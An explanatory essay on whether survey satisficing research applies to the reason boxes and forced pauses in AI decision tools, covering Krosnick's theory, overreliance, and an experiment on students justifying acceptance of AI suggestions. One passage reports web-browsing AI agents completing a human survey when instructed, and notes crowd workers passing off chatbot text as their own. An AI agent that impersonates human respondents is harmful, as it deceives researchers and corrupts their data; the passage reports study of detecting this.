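# Whether survey satisficing findings transfer to required reasoning prompts in AI decision tools

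## What are survey satisficing and required reasoning prompts?

Some AI decision tools require users to state a reason before they can accept or reject the system's advice. For example, an insurance claims handler might open a file on which the system has recommended payment. The "Accept" button stays grey until she types something into a box headed "Reason". She types "looks fine", clicks the button, and the payment goes out.

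A required reasoning prompt makes the user of an AI decision tool write a reason for a decision, presumably in the hope that having to write one will make the user look for one. A two-word answer doesn't show whether this happened. The user may have read the whole file and seen no point in describing it, or may have read nothing. Survey researchers have long seen people give answers just good enough to get past a question, which they call satisficing. Any inference from their findings that many users will write something empty in the reason box can be no firmer than the findings themselves, so those need to be examined first.

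### From economics to questionnaires

The word "satisficing" comes from the American social scientist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) criticized the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows nearly everything relevant about his surroundings, has stable and well-ordered preferences, and can calculate which action will best satisfy them. A year later, Simon introduced the word "satisfice" for what he thought real organisms do instead, which is to do well enough without, in general, optimizing. A woman selling her car satisfices if she takes the first offer above £4,000. She may miss a better offer, but she avoids weeks of phone calls and doesn't have to work out what the best possible offer would be.

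The seller isn't doing anything wrong, since she sets her own threshold and lives with the result. The idea became less flattering when the psychologist Jon Krosnick and the sociologist Duane Alwin brought it into survey research. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, pointed out that surveys require a lot of mental work for little reward. An interviewer wants to know how many times you saw a doctor last year, then what you think about one political controversy after another. Some people enjoy this or want to help, but many have probably had enough early on, and as the interview continues they start giving answers that are just good enough. The threshold is now the respondent's guess at what the researcher will accept, rather than her own standard for her own purposes.

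Krosnick (1991), in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures*, developed this into a theory with two grades of satisficing. Understanding the grades requires an account of what a careful answer involves. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divided answering an attitude question into four stages: the respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, applies them to form a judgement, and gives a response. Suppose the question is "How satisfied are you with the training your employer provides?", with a five-point scale.

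| Step | Careful answer | Weak satisficing | Strong satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Works out what counts as training, and over what period | Takes the first meaning that comes to mind | Skims the question |
| Recall | Thinks back over the year's courses, good and bad | Remembers last week's course and stops there | None |
| Judgement | Weighs the courses against one another | Goes by a rough impression | None |
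| Choosing a response | Finds the point on the scale that fits the judgement | Picks a point that is near enough | Picks a point that looks reasonable, or any point |

A weak satisficer goes through all four steps but puts too little effort into each, while a strong satisficer skips the middle two, so her answer isn't based on anything she knows or feels about the training. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, later treated careful answering and strong satisficing as the ends of a continuum. He wrote that a strong satisficer looks in the question's wording for a cue to a response she can easily select and, if necessary, defend, and that she chooses arbitrarily if she finds none.

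An answer typed into a reason box without any thought may not look empty. A claims handler who copies "damage consistent with policy terms" from the system's own recommendation gives a more presentable reason than one who types "looks fine", but may have done no more work.

### When people satisfice

Krosnick proposed that how likely a person is to satisfice depends on three conditions: the difficulty of the task, the person's ability, and their motivation. Difficulty includes obscure wording, answers that are hard to recall, the interviewer's pace, and distractions in the room. Ability includes general facility with complex thinking, practice in thinking about the topic, and having a ready-made opinion on it. In Krosnick's account, motivation depends on the personal importance of the topic, fatigue, the interviewer's behaviour, the belief that the survey will have some useful consequence,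 and need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Krosnick also noted that some people take part only because a course requires it or because they comply with requests more or less automatically, so they have agreed only to provide answers.

Krosnick thought the three conditions more likely to multiply one another's effects than to add up. Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, give his formula as:

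p(satisficing) = a₁(task difficulty) / (a₂(ability) × a₃(motivation))

The a's are weights for how much each condition counts. The formula doesn't produce a true probability, since nothing keeps the result below 1 and motivation has no natural unit, but it does show how the conditions combine. Suppose the weights are all 1 and a respondent has a difficulty of 4, an ability of 2 and a motivation of 2. The ratio is 1, and doubling her motivation lowers it to 0.5. For a respondent with twice her ability but the same task and motivation, the ratio starts at 0.5, and doubling his motivation lowers it to 0.25, half as large a drop. So extra motivation lowers the ratio most when ability is low or the task is hard. Because ability and motivation are multiplied, neither can make up for a near-total lack of the other. As motivation approaches zero, the ratio rises without limit, however able the person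 is. If the formula were right and applied to decision tools, expertise would do little to prevent empty reasons from an expert who saw no point in filling in the box.

The formula also treats difficulty and motivation as separate quantities, which they may not be, because a hard question can itself discourage people from trying. *Far From Ordinary Questions*, a presidential address in the journal *Public Opinion Quarterly*, described this effect as a part of survey measurement that had received little attention. If the effect is large, difficulty increases satisficing both directly and by reducing people's motivation to answer well.

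### How well the theory has held up

Krosnick called his claims about what encourages satisficing "speculations". Survey researchers have since produced a large literature that bears on them, and Roberts and colleagues systematically reviewed it. They searched for English-language journal articles from 1987 to 2015 that drew on the idea of satisficing, offered new data, and compared the quality of answers between groups that were expected to differ in how much they satisfice. They included 141 articles from 59 journals. Nearly two thirds of these articles reported experiments that varied the wording or format of a questionnaire.

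Each of the three conditions had a statistically significant effect in most of the articles that examined it: task difficulty in 58 of 78, motivation in 39 of 57, and ability in 39 of 64. In 32 of the 141 articles, none of the conditions had a significant effect. The theory's claim that the conditions amplify each other, which is why its formula multiplies them, has the least support. Sixty-four articles looked at more than one condition and so could have tested this claim, and half of them reported that the conditions do amplify each other. Some of the rest may have tested it and found nothing worth reporting, or never tested it.

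A significant result can contradict satisficing theory as well as support it. Choosing an option because of its place in the list behaved as predicted in 22 articles and contrary to prediction in 6, and "don't know" answers did so in 24 and 8. Results were more evenly split for agreeing with whatever statement the interviewer reads out (8 to 6) and for giving every item in a set the same rating (15 to 12). Roberts and colleagues suggest that such behaviour has other causes besides low effort, as some people and some cultures are more inclined to agree.

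A weakness throughout this literature is that hardly anyone has measured satisficing itself. Researchers measure a pattern in the answers, assume that respondents produced it by thinking less carefully, and then check whether it is more common where they would expect it under the theory. When it is not, they usually conclude that nobody was satisficing in that survey, and seldom that the theory is wrong. Roberts and colleagues found little interest in trying to falsify the theory. Their own counts also need some caution, because they reviewed only published articles, which favours positive results, and pairs of independent coders agreed just two thirds of the time on whether a study had measured motivation.

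Gaps in the 141 articles may matter as much as their results for the question of transfer. A reason box asks for free text, but most of the evidence concerns people ticking options, and only 8 of the articles used the length of answers to open questions as a sign of quality. Only 8 looked at accountability, the expectation of having to explain oneself to someone who may judge the answer, and only 4 looked at incentives. Accountability and incentives are among the first reasons people would give for expecting a professional at work to behave differently from a member of the public on the phone, but survey researchers have barely studied their effects.

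Studies from after the review's cut-off are also consistent with the theory being broadly right about the conditions that lead to satisficing, though the size of the effects varies considerably. Gideon, Helppie-McFall and Hsu (2017), in *Heaping at Round Numbers on Financial Questions*, found that rounding in answers about money was more common among respondents with low ability or motivation and on harder questions. Respondents rounded less when they consulted their records, which makes the task easier. Anson (2024), in *Does exposure to political content drive survey satisficing?*, ran a preregistered experiment (one whose design and predictions were filed beforehand) and found that three emotionally charged political questions raised satisficing by only about one percentage point.

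### How much harm it does

Satisficing can be common and still do little damage to survey data. In the largest test of this, *Assessing Survey Satisficing*, Vriesema and Gehlbach (2021) analysed the answers of 409,721 Californian pupils, almost all between third grade and the end of high school, to 25 questions about their social and emotional skills. They counted pupils as satisficing if they stopped before the end, skipped a question, or gave the same response to at least ten questions in a row. This definition was broad, since a single question missed by accident was enough, and 30.36% of the pupils met it. Most of them had skipped something (24.99% of all pupils). Only 5.38% of pupils gave ten identical answers in a row, but they spoiled far more of the data, with an average run of nearly 13 questions.

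Satisficing was widespread but had little effect on the survey's results. The two researchers compared average scores with and without the pupils who had given long runs of identical answers. The averages differed by 0.01 to 0.04 of a standard deviation, and by the usual rule of thumb even a "small" effect is at least 0.20. Correlations between the survey's four scales changed by at most 0.04. Leaving out pupils with missing answers changed the averages by no more than 0.06 of a standard deviation.

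These small shifts in the averages offer little reassurance about reason boxes. The averages barely moved because the pupils removed were few, not because their answers were nearly right. On the self-efficacy scale, removing 5.38% of the pupils shifted the mean by about 0.04 of a standard deviation, so those pupils must have scored around 0.7 of a standard deviation away from everyone else, which is a large gap. Survey users can tolerate such answers because they care about the average over hundreds of thousands of pupils. The claims handler's decision takes effect individually, so if she approved that payment without thinking, the care her colleagues took over other files does nothing to correct it.

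Satisficing can do more than slight damage even in surveys. Krosnick and Alwin used the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, in which interviewers had asked a random third of the sample to rate how important it is for a child to have each of thirteen good qualities, such as honesty and neatness. Almost 10% gave all thirteen the same rating, and another 10.9% did so for all but one or two. Earlier research in which parents ranked the qualities suggested that people who value obedience more tend to value independence less. In the full set of ratings, the correlation between the two was only −0.12, but it strengthened to a peak of −0.47 as Krosnick and Alwin removed the respondents who had made the fewest distinctions. Part of this change may come from the procedure, because removing people who rate everything alike necessarily leaves those whose ratings differ more.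 But Krosnick and Alwin also removed far more than one in twenty of their respondents, which alone could explain much of the contrast with the pupils.

In the same data, more educated respondents drew more distinctions between the qualities, as the theory predicts (a correlation of 0.25). Parents drew no more distinctions than people without children, although the subject surely meant more to them. Being a parent is a crude measure of caring about a question, and the parents' answers had no effect on their lives. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people satisfice less just because a subject is close to them.

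### Reason boxes, forced pauses and overreliance

Designers add friction to AI decision tools to reduce overreliance, which means following the AI's advice when it is wrong. A claims handler overrelies, for example, if she accepts a recommendation to pay for flood damage under a policy that excludes floods. Counting such errors is not enough to judge a remedy. Suppose the AI makes 100 recommendations, 80 sound and 20 flawed. A handler who accepts them all makes 20 errors of overreliance. If a new warning makes her suspicious and she accepts only 40 of the sound recommendations and 10 of the flawed ones, her overreliance halves, but she does no better than chance at telling sound advice from flawed. A good remedy would improve this discrimination, so that she might accept 76 of the 80 sound recommendations and only 4 of the 20 flawed ones.

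A required reasoning prompt tries to make the user think by requiring a reason before the decision goes through. It may apply to every decision, as in the claims handler's case, or only when the user goes against the system. For example, hospital software may require a doctor who dismisses a drug warning to enter a reason, called an override reason. The prompt may offer a blank box or a menu of stock reasons. Either way, the software can check that the user has entered something, and perhaps that it is long enough, but checking that the user thought about the decision is much harder. Perfunctory compliance means meeting the formal demand without doing the thinking the prompt was meant to cause, and it is the closest equivalent in a decision tool to satisficing in a survey.

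Cognitive forcing functions are a wider family of features that interrupt quick judgement at the moment of decision. One version holds back the AI's recommendation for thirty seconds while the handler looks at the file. Another makes her enter her own verdict, pay or refuse, before she sees the system's. Neither requires a written justification, which she could fill with empty text, but she can still ignore the file for thirty seconds or enter a guess just to see the recommendation.

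These designs draw on dual-process theory, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made widely known in 2011. It distinguishes fast thinking, which is automatic and takes little effort, from slow thinking, which is deliberate and tiring. A handler who immediately feels that a confident recommendation is right is thinking fast, and a forced pause is meant to give her time to think slowly before she clicks. Satisficing theory fits this distinction imperfectly. Krosnick wrote of respondents who compromise their standards to save energy, which sounds like a decision, but Roberts and colleagues point out that on Kahneman's account people also take shortcuts without choosing to. Very few of the articles they reviewed addressed whether satisficing is a choice. The difference matters in practice for tool designers. If the handler who types "looks fine" has weighed the effort and decided against it,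 a better reason to bother, such as a supervisor who reads the entries, should change what she does. If she never noticed that there was anything to weigh, the supervisor may get longer entries about files she still hasn't thought about.

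## How does using an AI tool differ from answering a survey?

A claims handler who must enter a reason in an AI tool is in much the same position as a survey respondent. Neither asked for the extra work, both can get past the question with a few words or a click, and both have grounds to suspect that nobody will read their answer. If people often do the minimum in surveys, it would be odd if they never did so at work.

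Human-computer interaction researchers Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, apply the survey researchers' term "satisficing" to accepting an AI's suggestions to save time and effort. They use it for the decision, not for any reason given with it. The claims handler can accept a recommendation without checking it, and she can also fill in the reason box without thinking, whereas a survey respondent can cut corners only on her answer because that is all she produces.

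### Seven differences

| | Survey respondent | User of an AI decision tool | Perfunctory compliance in the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a bad answer | Falls on the researcher | Falls on the customer, the employer and sometimes the user | Less likely |
| Correct answer | None for questions of opinion | Usually exists and may come to light | Less likely, unless the AI is nearly always right |
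| Knowledge | Often thin | Often includes training in the subject | Less likely, though experts may see no need to explain |
| Place of the answer | Is the whole task | Interrupts the task | More likely |
| Ready-made reason | At most a hint in the question's wording | Often there in the AI's own text | More likely |
| Recurrence | Ends with the questionnaire | Returns with every file | More likely |
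| Name on the answer | Often none | Usually a login | Less likely, if somebody reads the entries |

A survey respondent who rates her training at random loses nothing. If a claims handler using an AI tool pays a flood claim under a policy that excludes floods, her employer loses money and she may have to explain the mistake. That should make her more careful about the decision, but it gives her much less reason to care about the reasoning box, because a correct payment is correct whatever she types there.

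Like the handler's decisions, some survey questions have a correct answer (how many times did you see a doctor?), but the respondent rarely learns whether she got it right. The handler may learn months later, when an auditor reopens the file. However, if 95 of every 100 recommendations are sound, a handler who accepts them all without reading the files will be right 95% of the time, and she may conclude from experience that reading is a waste of effort.

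Knowledge corresponds to what Krosnick called ability, and on his account it should reduce satisficing. A trained handler can spot the flood exclusion that a member of the public would miss. But she may also see immediately that a claim is good and find it tiresome to explain why. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) proposes that users with high perceived expertise find AI advice itself burdensome, partly because they must keep judging whether to trust it. If so, the reason box adds to work that the conscientious expert is already doing.

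Answering questions is the respondent's task, but the handler is trying to settle claims and has to fill in the box before she can move on to the next one. Designers interrupt people on purpose, and Chen and Schmidt (2024) argue in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* that a well-placed interruption can break into automatic behaviour. Gao and colleagues, however, suggest that people writing with an AI may ignore or feel overwhelmed by anything that comes with each suggestion. Their experiment didn't test this conjecture, because it showed participants a single overview of the AI's supposed values before they started writing. A bored respondent can also hang up, but the handler can't leave the claim undecided, so her boredom would show up as empty reasons.

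Someone using an AI tool also has better material to copy than a survey respondent does. Krosnick's strong satisficer looks for hints of a defensible answer in a question's wording, while an AI recommendation may come with a complete justification. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students had to justify accepting or rejecting eight AI suggestions for revising their own draft proposals. The researchers had designed four of the suggestions to be flawed. One flawed suggestion recommended a structure that didn't suit a proposal, and some students who accepted it repeated its claim of better flow or readability without asking whether the structure was right for what they were writing.

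The effect of repetition is harder to judge. A handler who settles 40 claims a day for 220 days a year fills in the box 8,800 times, and she will soon learn the shortest acceptable entry. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, some students settled on a stock phrase within eight suggestions, rejecting every flawed one with the words "Not really necessary". All four rejections were correct, but it isn't clear whether the students thought about each suggestion. However, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), a study of people who do small paid jobs online over long periods, found satisficing in only a small portion of them. Those workers could avoid jobs that they thought likely to end in rejection, which a handler with a queue of files can't do.

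Finally, surveys often promise anonymity, while a workplace tool normally records who was logged in. Recording the handler's name should discourage empty entries if she expects someone to look at them, but may make little difference otherwise. The students wrote anonymously and for no grade, so in this respect they were closer to survey respondents than to the handler.

Stakes, correct answers and knowledge mainly encourage users to take care over the decision, while the interruption, the ready-made wording and the repetition mainly tempt them to put little effort into the reasoning box. So a fair number of users might decide carefully but then write a worthless explanation, which has no real equivalent in a survey.

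### Behaviour, causes and remedies

Applying survey findings to decision tools involves three claims about what people do, why they do it, and what would stop them. Each could be true without the others.

The behaviour is the easiest to check, because anyone with access to the entries can read them. Most of the forms of survey satisficing that *Submitting surveys via a conversational interface* (2020) lists have obvious counterparts in a reason box, such as "n/a", a string of random letters, or one phrase pasted into every file. Finding them would show that people put little effort into their entries, but not that their decisions were worse than before or that the prompt had failed to improve them.

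If the causes of satisficing also transfer, Krosnick's three factors, task difficulty, ability and motivation, should predict who writes empty reasons and when. The closest evidence is about overreliance on AI rather than written reasons. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that people relied less on wrong advice when offered a bonus for doing the task well, and more when the AI's explanation was harder to understand. The paper concludes that overreliance is "at least, in part, a strategic choice", which is consistent with the version of satisficing theory in which people weigh whether the effort is worthwhile.

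In the same experiments, when the task was harder, people used the AI's explanations and overrelied on the AI less than people who saw only its predictions. When a survey question is harder, a careful answer just takes more effort. With an AI tool, a harder task also makes checking the AI's explanation more attractive than working everything out alone, so difficulty can lead people to check. Anyone applying Krosnick's theory to a decision tool therefore has to specify whether the difficulty lies in the case, the explanation, or putting a reason into words.

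Remedies are the least likely of the three to transfer intact. In a 2023 review, Blazek and Siegel drew on research into careless, random and inattentive answers to collect ways of preventing satisficing, because earlier reviews had concentrated on detecting it. A survey researcher who follows Krosnick would ask fewer and easier questions, because she wants the answer and doesn't need it to take effort. A reasoning prompt is meant to make the user think, so replacing its blank box with a menu of stock reasons may produce tidier entries but remove that thinking.

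People who are blocked from the easiest shortcut may just take another. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) disabled copying and pasting in an online survey to discourage people from letting a chatbot write their answers. The 51 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The researchers estimate that at least 27.5% may have used a chatbot anyway. They also found that 29.4% gave low-quality answers, such as a bare "yes" to an open question or an unrelated "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. The marketplace has a poor reputation, and Xu and Malkin suspect that the same block would work better elsewhere. Still, stopping the handler from pasting the AI's words into the box may not make her think of her own.

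### Three possible results

To find out whether a prompt works, an experimenter needs to know which advice is flawed, usually because she planted the flaws, and to compare what people accept with and without the prompt. Reading the entries isn't enough. In an invented example, handlers without a prompt accept 90% of sound recommendations and 60% of flawed ones.

| | Sound advice accepted | Flawed advice accepted |
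|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 90% | 60% |
| Prompt, empty compliance | 90% | 60% |
| Prompt, general suspicion | 72% | 33% |
| Prompt, real evaluation | 90% | 33% |

With empty compliance, handlers type their reasons but accept the same advice they would have accepted anyway. With general suspicion, they reject more advice, both sound and flawed, perhaps because they take the request for a reason as a sign that something is wrong. With real evaluation, they reject more of the flawed advice only.

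Overreliance falls by the same amount in the last two rows, but the insurer's total errors would be very different. With the same mix of 80 sound and 20 flawed recommendations, handlers make 20 errors per hundred without the prompt (8 sound ones refused and 12 flawed ones accepted). Real evaluation cuts this to about 15, but general suspicion raises it to 29 because handlers then refuse about 22 sound recommendations.

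Handlers in the suspicion row are no better at telling sound advice from flawed advice, even though their acceptance of flawed advice falls by 27 points and their acceptance of sound advice by only 18. A handler might form an impression of how sound each recommendation is and accept those above some threshold. Sound advice makes a better impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. If the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold by 0.7 of a standard deviation lowers acceptance from 90% to 72% for sound advice and from 60% to 33% for flawed advice. Acceptance of flawed advice falls further because more of it was close to the threshold. A larger fall for flawed advice therefore doesn't establish that handlers are evaluating the recommendations. The clearest sign that they are is a fall in acceptance of flawed advice while acceptance of sound advice holds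 steady.

Unchanged acceptance is ambiguous too, because a handler who never looked at the file will accept what she always accepted, and so may one who read every page but doesn't know that the policy excludes floods. The time she spent and what she wrote can help distinguish these cases. The average acceptance rate alone also can't show whether the prompt worked for every handler. If half evaluate the advice properly and half answer the prompt without evaluating it, acceptance of flawed advice in this example would fall to between 46% and 47%, even though the prompt did nothing for the second half.

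### Who takes part in the experiments

Many experiments on AI advice recruit paid online participants. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 papers in which these crowd workers made decisions with an AI's help, and warn that pay can replace the decision's stakes as the main motive. Of the 97 papers, 52 mentioned a bonus, most often for good performance, and only 12 discussed how incentives might have affected the results. A bonus for accuracy gives participants something to lose by being careless, which survey respondents seldom have, but losing a bonus is far less serious than a real claimant not getting her money.

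These participants may be more inclined to satisfice than other people who answer questionnaires. *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites a 2016 study by Hamby and Taylor, who found that Mechanical Turk workers motivated by money were more likely to satisfice than undergraduates earning course credit. If crowd workers write empty reasons in an experiment, part of the explanation may be that the experiment is much like a survey. The result would then be weak evidence about whether the inference holds for professionals.

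Experimenters commonly remove participants who pay no attention. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) recruited 493 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. It dropped 66 who failed to set two sliders as instructed, 52 who couldn't pick out the AI's accuracy from a list after the task, and 2 who had given runs of identical answers. That left 373, a loss of 24%. Inattention can be much rarer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 fact-checkers from a pool that Prolific had already vetted, paid them £15 an hour, and lost only 4 to attention checks.

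Removing such people makes sense when the aim is to study how attentive people treat AI advice, but it is a problem when the question is how many users will fail to engage. Someone who can't say how accurate the AI was may be the kind of person who accepts its advice without reading it, and survey researchers count runs of identical answers as satisficing. Suppose a prompt lowers acceptance of flawed advice by 30 percentage points among people who read, and has no effect on the fifth of the sample who don't. Removing the non-readers would give an estimate of 30 points, although the effect across everyone recruited was 24. In an office where half the staff have stopped reading, the effect would be 15. If the check comes after the task, the prompt may also have changed who passes, and the groups with and without the prompt would then no longer be comparable.

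Survey participants can now also use chatbots as a shortcut. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy, and flagged participants who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. These are estimates, because the researchers couldn't independently confirm who had used a chatbot. Across the main versions of the survey, 67.4% of the flagged participants passed a simple comprehension question, compared with 90.9% of the others. But nearly all the flagged participants were Mechanical Turk workers, so the gap may have more to do with that marketplace than with chatbot use.

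On one open question, the flagged answers had a median length of 31 words and the rest 12. A minimum word count in a reason box would therefore let the chatbot's answers through and block many of the honest ones. Users also may not have to paste the answers in themselves. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three web-browsing AI agents to fill in the survey. With the plainest instruction, Perplexity's agent completed it in all ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude in five, while Google's Gemini refused every time.

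Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers that seemed to be written by a chatbot, and 25 of the 44 had excluded them. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself, so people who aren't paid by the task do this too. Excluding such answers makes sense when a survey is meant to find out what people think about a topic such as drones. In a test of a reasoning prompt, however, the experimenter needs to count reasons that users got from a chatbot, because they are a form of perfunctory compliance.

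## Does having to write a reason improve judgement of AI suggestions?

In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, students who had to write a reason for each decision accepted 41% of the AI's flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for students who made the same decisions without giving reasons. The two groups accepted sound suggestions at similar rates, 86% with the requirement and 81% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Many of the written reasons were nearly empty, as the survey findings might suggest, but the students who had to write them still chose better.

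### The experiment

The experiment took place during a data science class at an American university. The students had 20 minutes to draft a proposal for using educational data to test their side of a debate about teaching. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then wrote eight suggestions for each draft, with one sound and one flawed suggestion on each of its theory, data, analysis and writing. The first author checked 152 of the suggestions, because a language model doesn't always produce bad advice when asked to. All the flawed suggestions had the intended flaw, but five of those meant to be sound also had a problem.

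The students saw all eight suggestions at once, with a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes. Each student was randomly assigned to one of three groups. One group of 64 accepted or rejected each suggestion and wrote a brief reason each time. Another 65 did the same without giving reasons. The remaining 62 first chose whether to accept all, some or none of the suggestions, a choice similar to the one commercial writing assistants offer. A software fault then prevented students who chose "some" from picking more than one suggestion, so Tao and colleagues used this group only to measure how many students accepted everything.

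Having to decide on each suggestion separately made almost no difference to how many students accepted all of them. Of the students who could accept the whole list with a single choice, 32% did so, compared with 31% of those who had to make eight separate decisions. Among students who had to give reasons, 16% accepted everything. The drop from 31% to 16% is based on small numbers (20 students accepted everything without having to give reasons, and 10 did when reasons were required), and a gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time if reasons had no effect.

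Students who accepted everything were also much quicker. These are the median times for all eight decisions:

| | Accepted all eight | Rejected at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | 53 seconds | 121 seconds |
| Decisions with reasons | 123 seconds | 297 seconds |

When reasons were required, the ten students who accepted every suggestion typically spent about 15 seconds on each one, including reading it, deciding and typing a reason. Their reasons tended to be short and superficial, and they sometimes gave the same reason for several suggestions. They are the experiment's clearest cases of perfunctory compliance.

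### How much better did the students choose?

Psychologists measure discrimination, separately from a general willingness to accept advice, with a number called d-prime. In terms of the two bell curves in the claims handlers' example, it is the distance between the centre of the curve for sound advice and the centre of the curve for flawed advice. To calculate it, count each accepted sound suggestion as a hit and each accepted flawed suggestion as a false alarm:

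d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the two groups of students this gives:

Without reasons: z(81%) − z(65%) = 0.88 − 0.39 ≈ 0.5

With reasons: z(86%) − z(41%) = 1.08 − (−0.23) ≈ 1.3

A person with a d-prime of 0 can't tell sound advice from flawed advice. With a d-prime of 0.5, someone who saw one sound and one flawed suggestion side by side would pick the sound one about 64% of the time, and with 1.3, about 82% of the time. The increase from 0.5 to 1.3 is a large improvement, but judgement at 1.3 is still far from reliable.

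The calculation is only an illustration, because Tao and colleagues didn't use d-prime and pooled percentages treat each group as if it were one person making hundreds of decisions. Their statistical model allowed for some students accepting more suggestions than others, and for some suggestions being more tempting. In that model, having to give a reason cut the odds of accepting a flawed suggestion by about 73% but had no detectable effect on the odds of accepting a sound one. Students accepted each of the four flawed suggestions less often when they had to give reasons, so the result doesn't depend on a single obvious blunder.

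Acceptance of flawed suggestions fell from 65% to 41%, while acceptance of sound ones held steady at about 81%, which matches the "real evaluation" outcome. If people had become more suspicious of all suggestions, d-prime would have stayed at 0.5 and acceptance of sound suggestions would have fallen to about 60%.

The drop in the number of students who accepted everything was too small to explain the whole improvement. In the group without reasons, the 31% who accepted everything contributed 31 of the 65 percentage points of flawed acceptance, and everyone else contributed the other 34. If the prompt had only led half of the students who accepted everything to start choosing, and they had rejected all four flawed suggestions, flawed acceptance would have fallen to about 50%. It fell to 41%, so the prompt must also have improved the choices of students who would have rejected something anyway,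 assuming the random draw produced comparable groups.

### What they wrote

Anyone who read only the students' written reasons would probably have guessed that the prompt had failed. When students accepted a flawed suggestion, the most common reason was a vague endorsement such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others relied on a general rule. One student accepted a made-up theory with fictitious references because "extra evidence always nice", and others assumed that any additional data source must make a study more credible. Some repeated the AI's argument for the change. Very few who accepted a flawed suggestion had considered how it related to their own argument, and those few still missed the flaw.

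The reasons for rejecting flawed suggestions were better, but how much better depended on the flaw.

| Subject | What was wrong with the suggestion | Commonest reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references | It contradicts the student's argument or has no bearing on it (24 students) |
| Data | Data source irrelevant to the proposal | It falls outside the proposal's topic (20) |
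| Analysis | Illogical reading of the possible results | The logic is wrong (22) |
| Writing | Main hypothesis placed after a long background section | The change isn't needed (12) |

Students caught the illogical analysis for the right reason. They could spot the bad inference from the text alone, without knowing the subject. To catch the made-up theory, they had to doubt that it existed, and only 14 of the rejections mentioned a factual error. One student had tried and failed to verify the theory, and thought the journal's name sounded fabricated. Others knew enough about learning to see that the claim was wrong, or held off until they could read more.

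Of the 24 students who rejected the theory because it didn't suit their argument, 18 gave no other reason. One asked why anyone arguing for one side would propose evidence against it. A student who thinks like this has made the right decision by luck. She might well have accepted a fictitious theory that supported her argument, and she might turn down a sound suggestion to discuss a real objection. Tao and colleagues point out that their measure does not distinguish such a student from one who spotted the fabrication. So the rise in d-prime shows that students accepted less bad advice in this experiment, but part of that improvement may not carry over to advice with different flaws.

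### Time, suspicion or reasoning

Students who had to give reasons also spent longer on the task. Among those who rejected at least one suggestion, the median time was 176 seconds longer with reasons than without, or 22 seconds per suggestion. Students spent some of that time typing, but they may have spent the rest taking a second look at the advice, which might help just as much without any writing. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of justifying a decision from the effect of the time and effort it takes. They suggest a further experiment in which another group writes something equally long but unrelated to evaluating the advice.

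This limitation weakens the claim in their discussion section that the demand for a reason is "the effective ingredient". Students who made eight separate decisions without giving reasons accepted every suggestion as often as students who could accept them all with one choice, so more clicks alone aren't enough. But the comparison doesn't rule out that spending several more minutes with the suggestions would have been enough. Features that slow people down without asking for a reason therefore need to be tested separately.

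Suspicion is the other rival explanation. A student who has to defend each decision may infer that some of the suggestions are bad. Tao and colleagues reply that suspicion should have reduced acceptance of sound suggestions too. That would be true if students became warier of everything, but suspicion could also have made them look for errors more carefully, and so reject the flawed suggestions and keep the sound ones. In that case, a blunt warning that half the suggestions were wrong might have worked as well as the reason box, and the general note about AI mistakes, which every student saw, was too familiar to have the same effect.

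An insurer that only wants fewer wrong payments may not need to know which explanation is right, at least at first. But the answer matters a good deal for whether survey findings apply here. If the prompt helps by making people look again, a tool could fill up with worthless entries and still improve decisions. If it helps by making them work out a reason, worthless entries are a sign that the benefit is being lost. Any benefit from suspicion seems the least likely to last, because a claims handler who sees the same box on every file will soon stop taking it as a hint that something is wrong.

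Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a good AI tool would produce. Tao and colleagues chose that proportion to see differences within a single session, and they warn against treating the acceptance rates as estimates for real use. The prompt would prevent fewer errors if flawed suggestions were rarer. If 5 of every 100 recommendations to a claims handler were flawed, a 24-point fall in flawed acceptance would prevent about 1.2 wrong acceptances per hundred files. Writing the hundred reasons, at 22 extra seconds each, would take her about 37 minutes. Whether the prompt is worth that time depends on how much a wrong payment costs and whether the 24-point fall would last after weeks in which nearly every recommendation was right.

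Tao and colleagues think the lack of grading may have weakened the effect, because students had little incentive to put effort into their reasons. But other features of the setting probably strengthened it. Teaching assistants were in the room, and the instructors had presented the exercise as preparation for a class discussion that followed straight afterwards. Students who expected to compare decisions with their neighbours in a few minutes had some reason to think about them, even if the software didn't record their names. The eight suggestions also concerned a proposal each student had just written, whereas the handler is reading about a stranger's kitchen.

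### Crowd workers who had to quote the page

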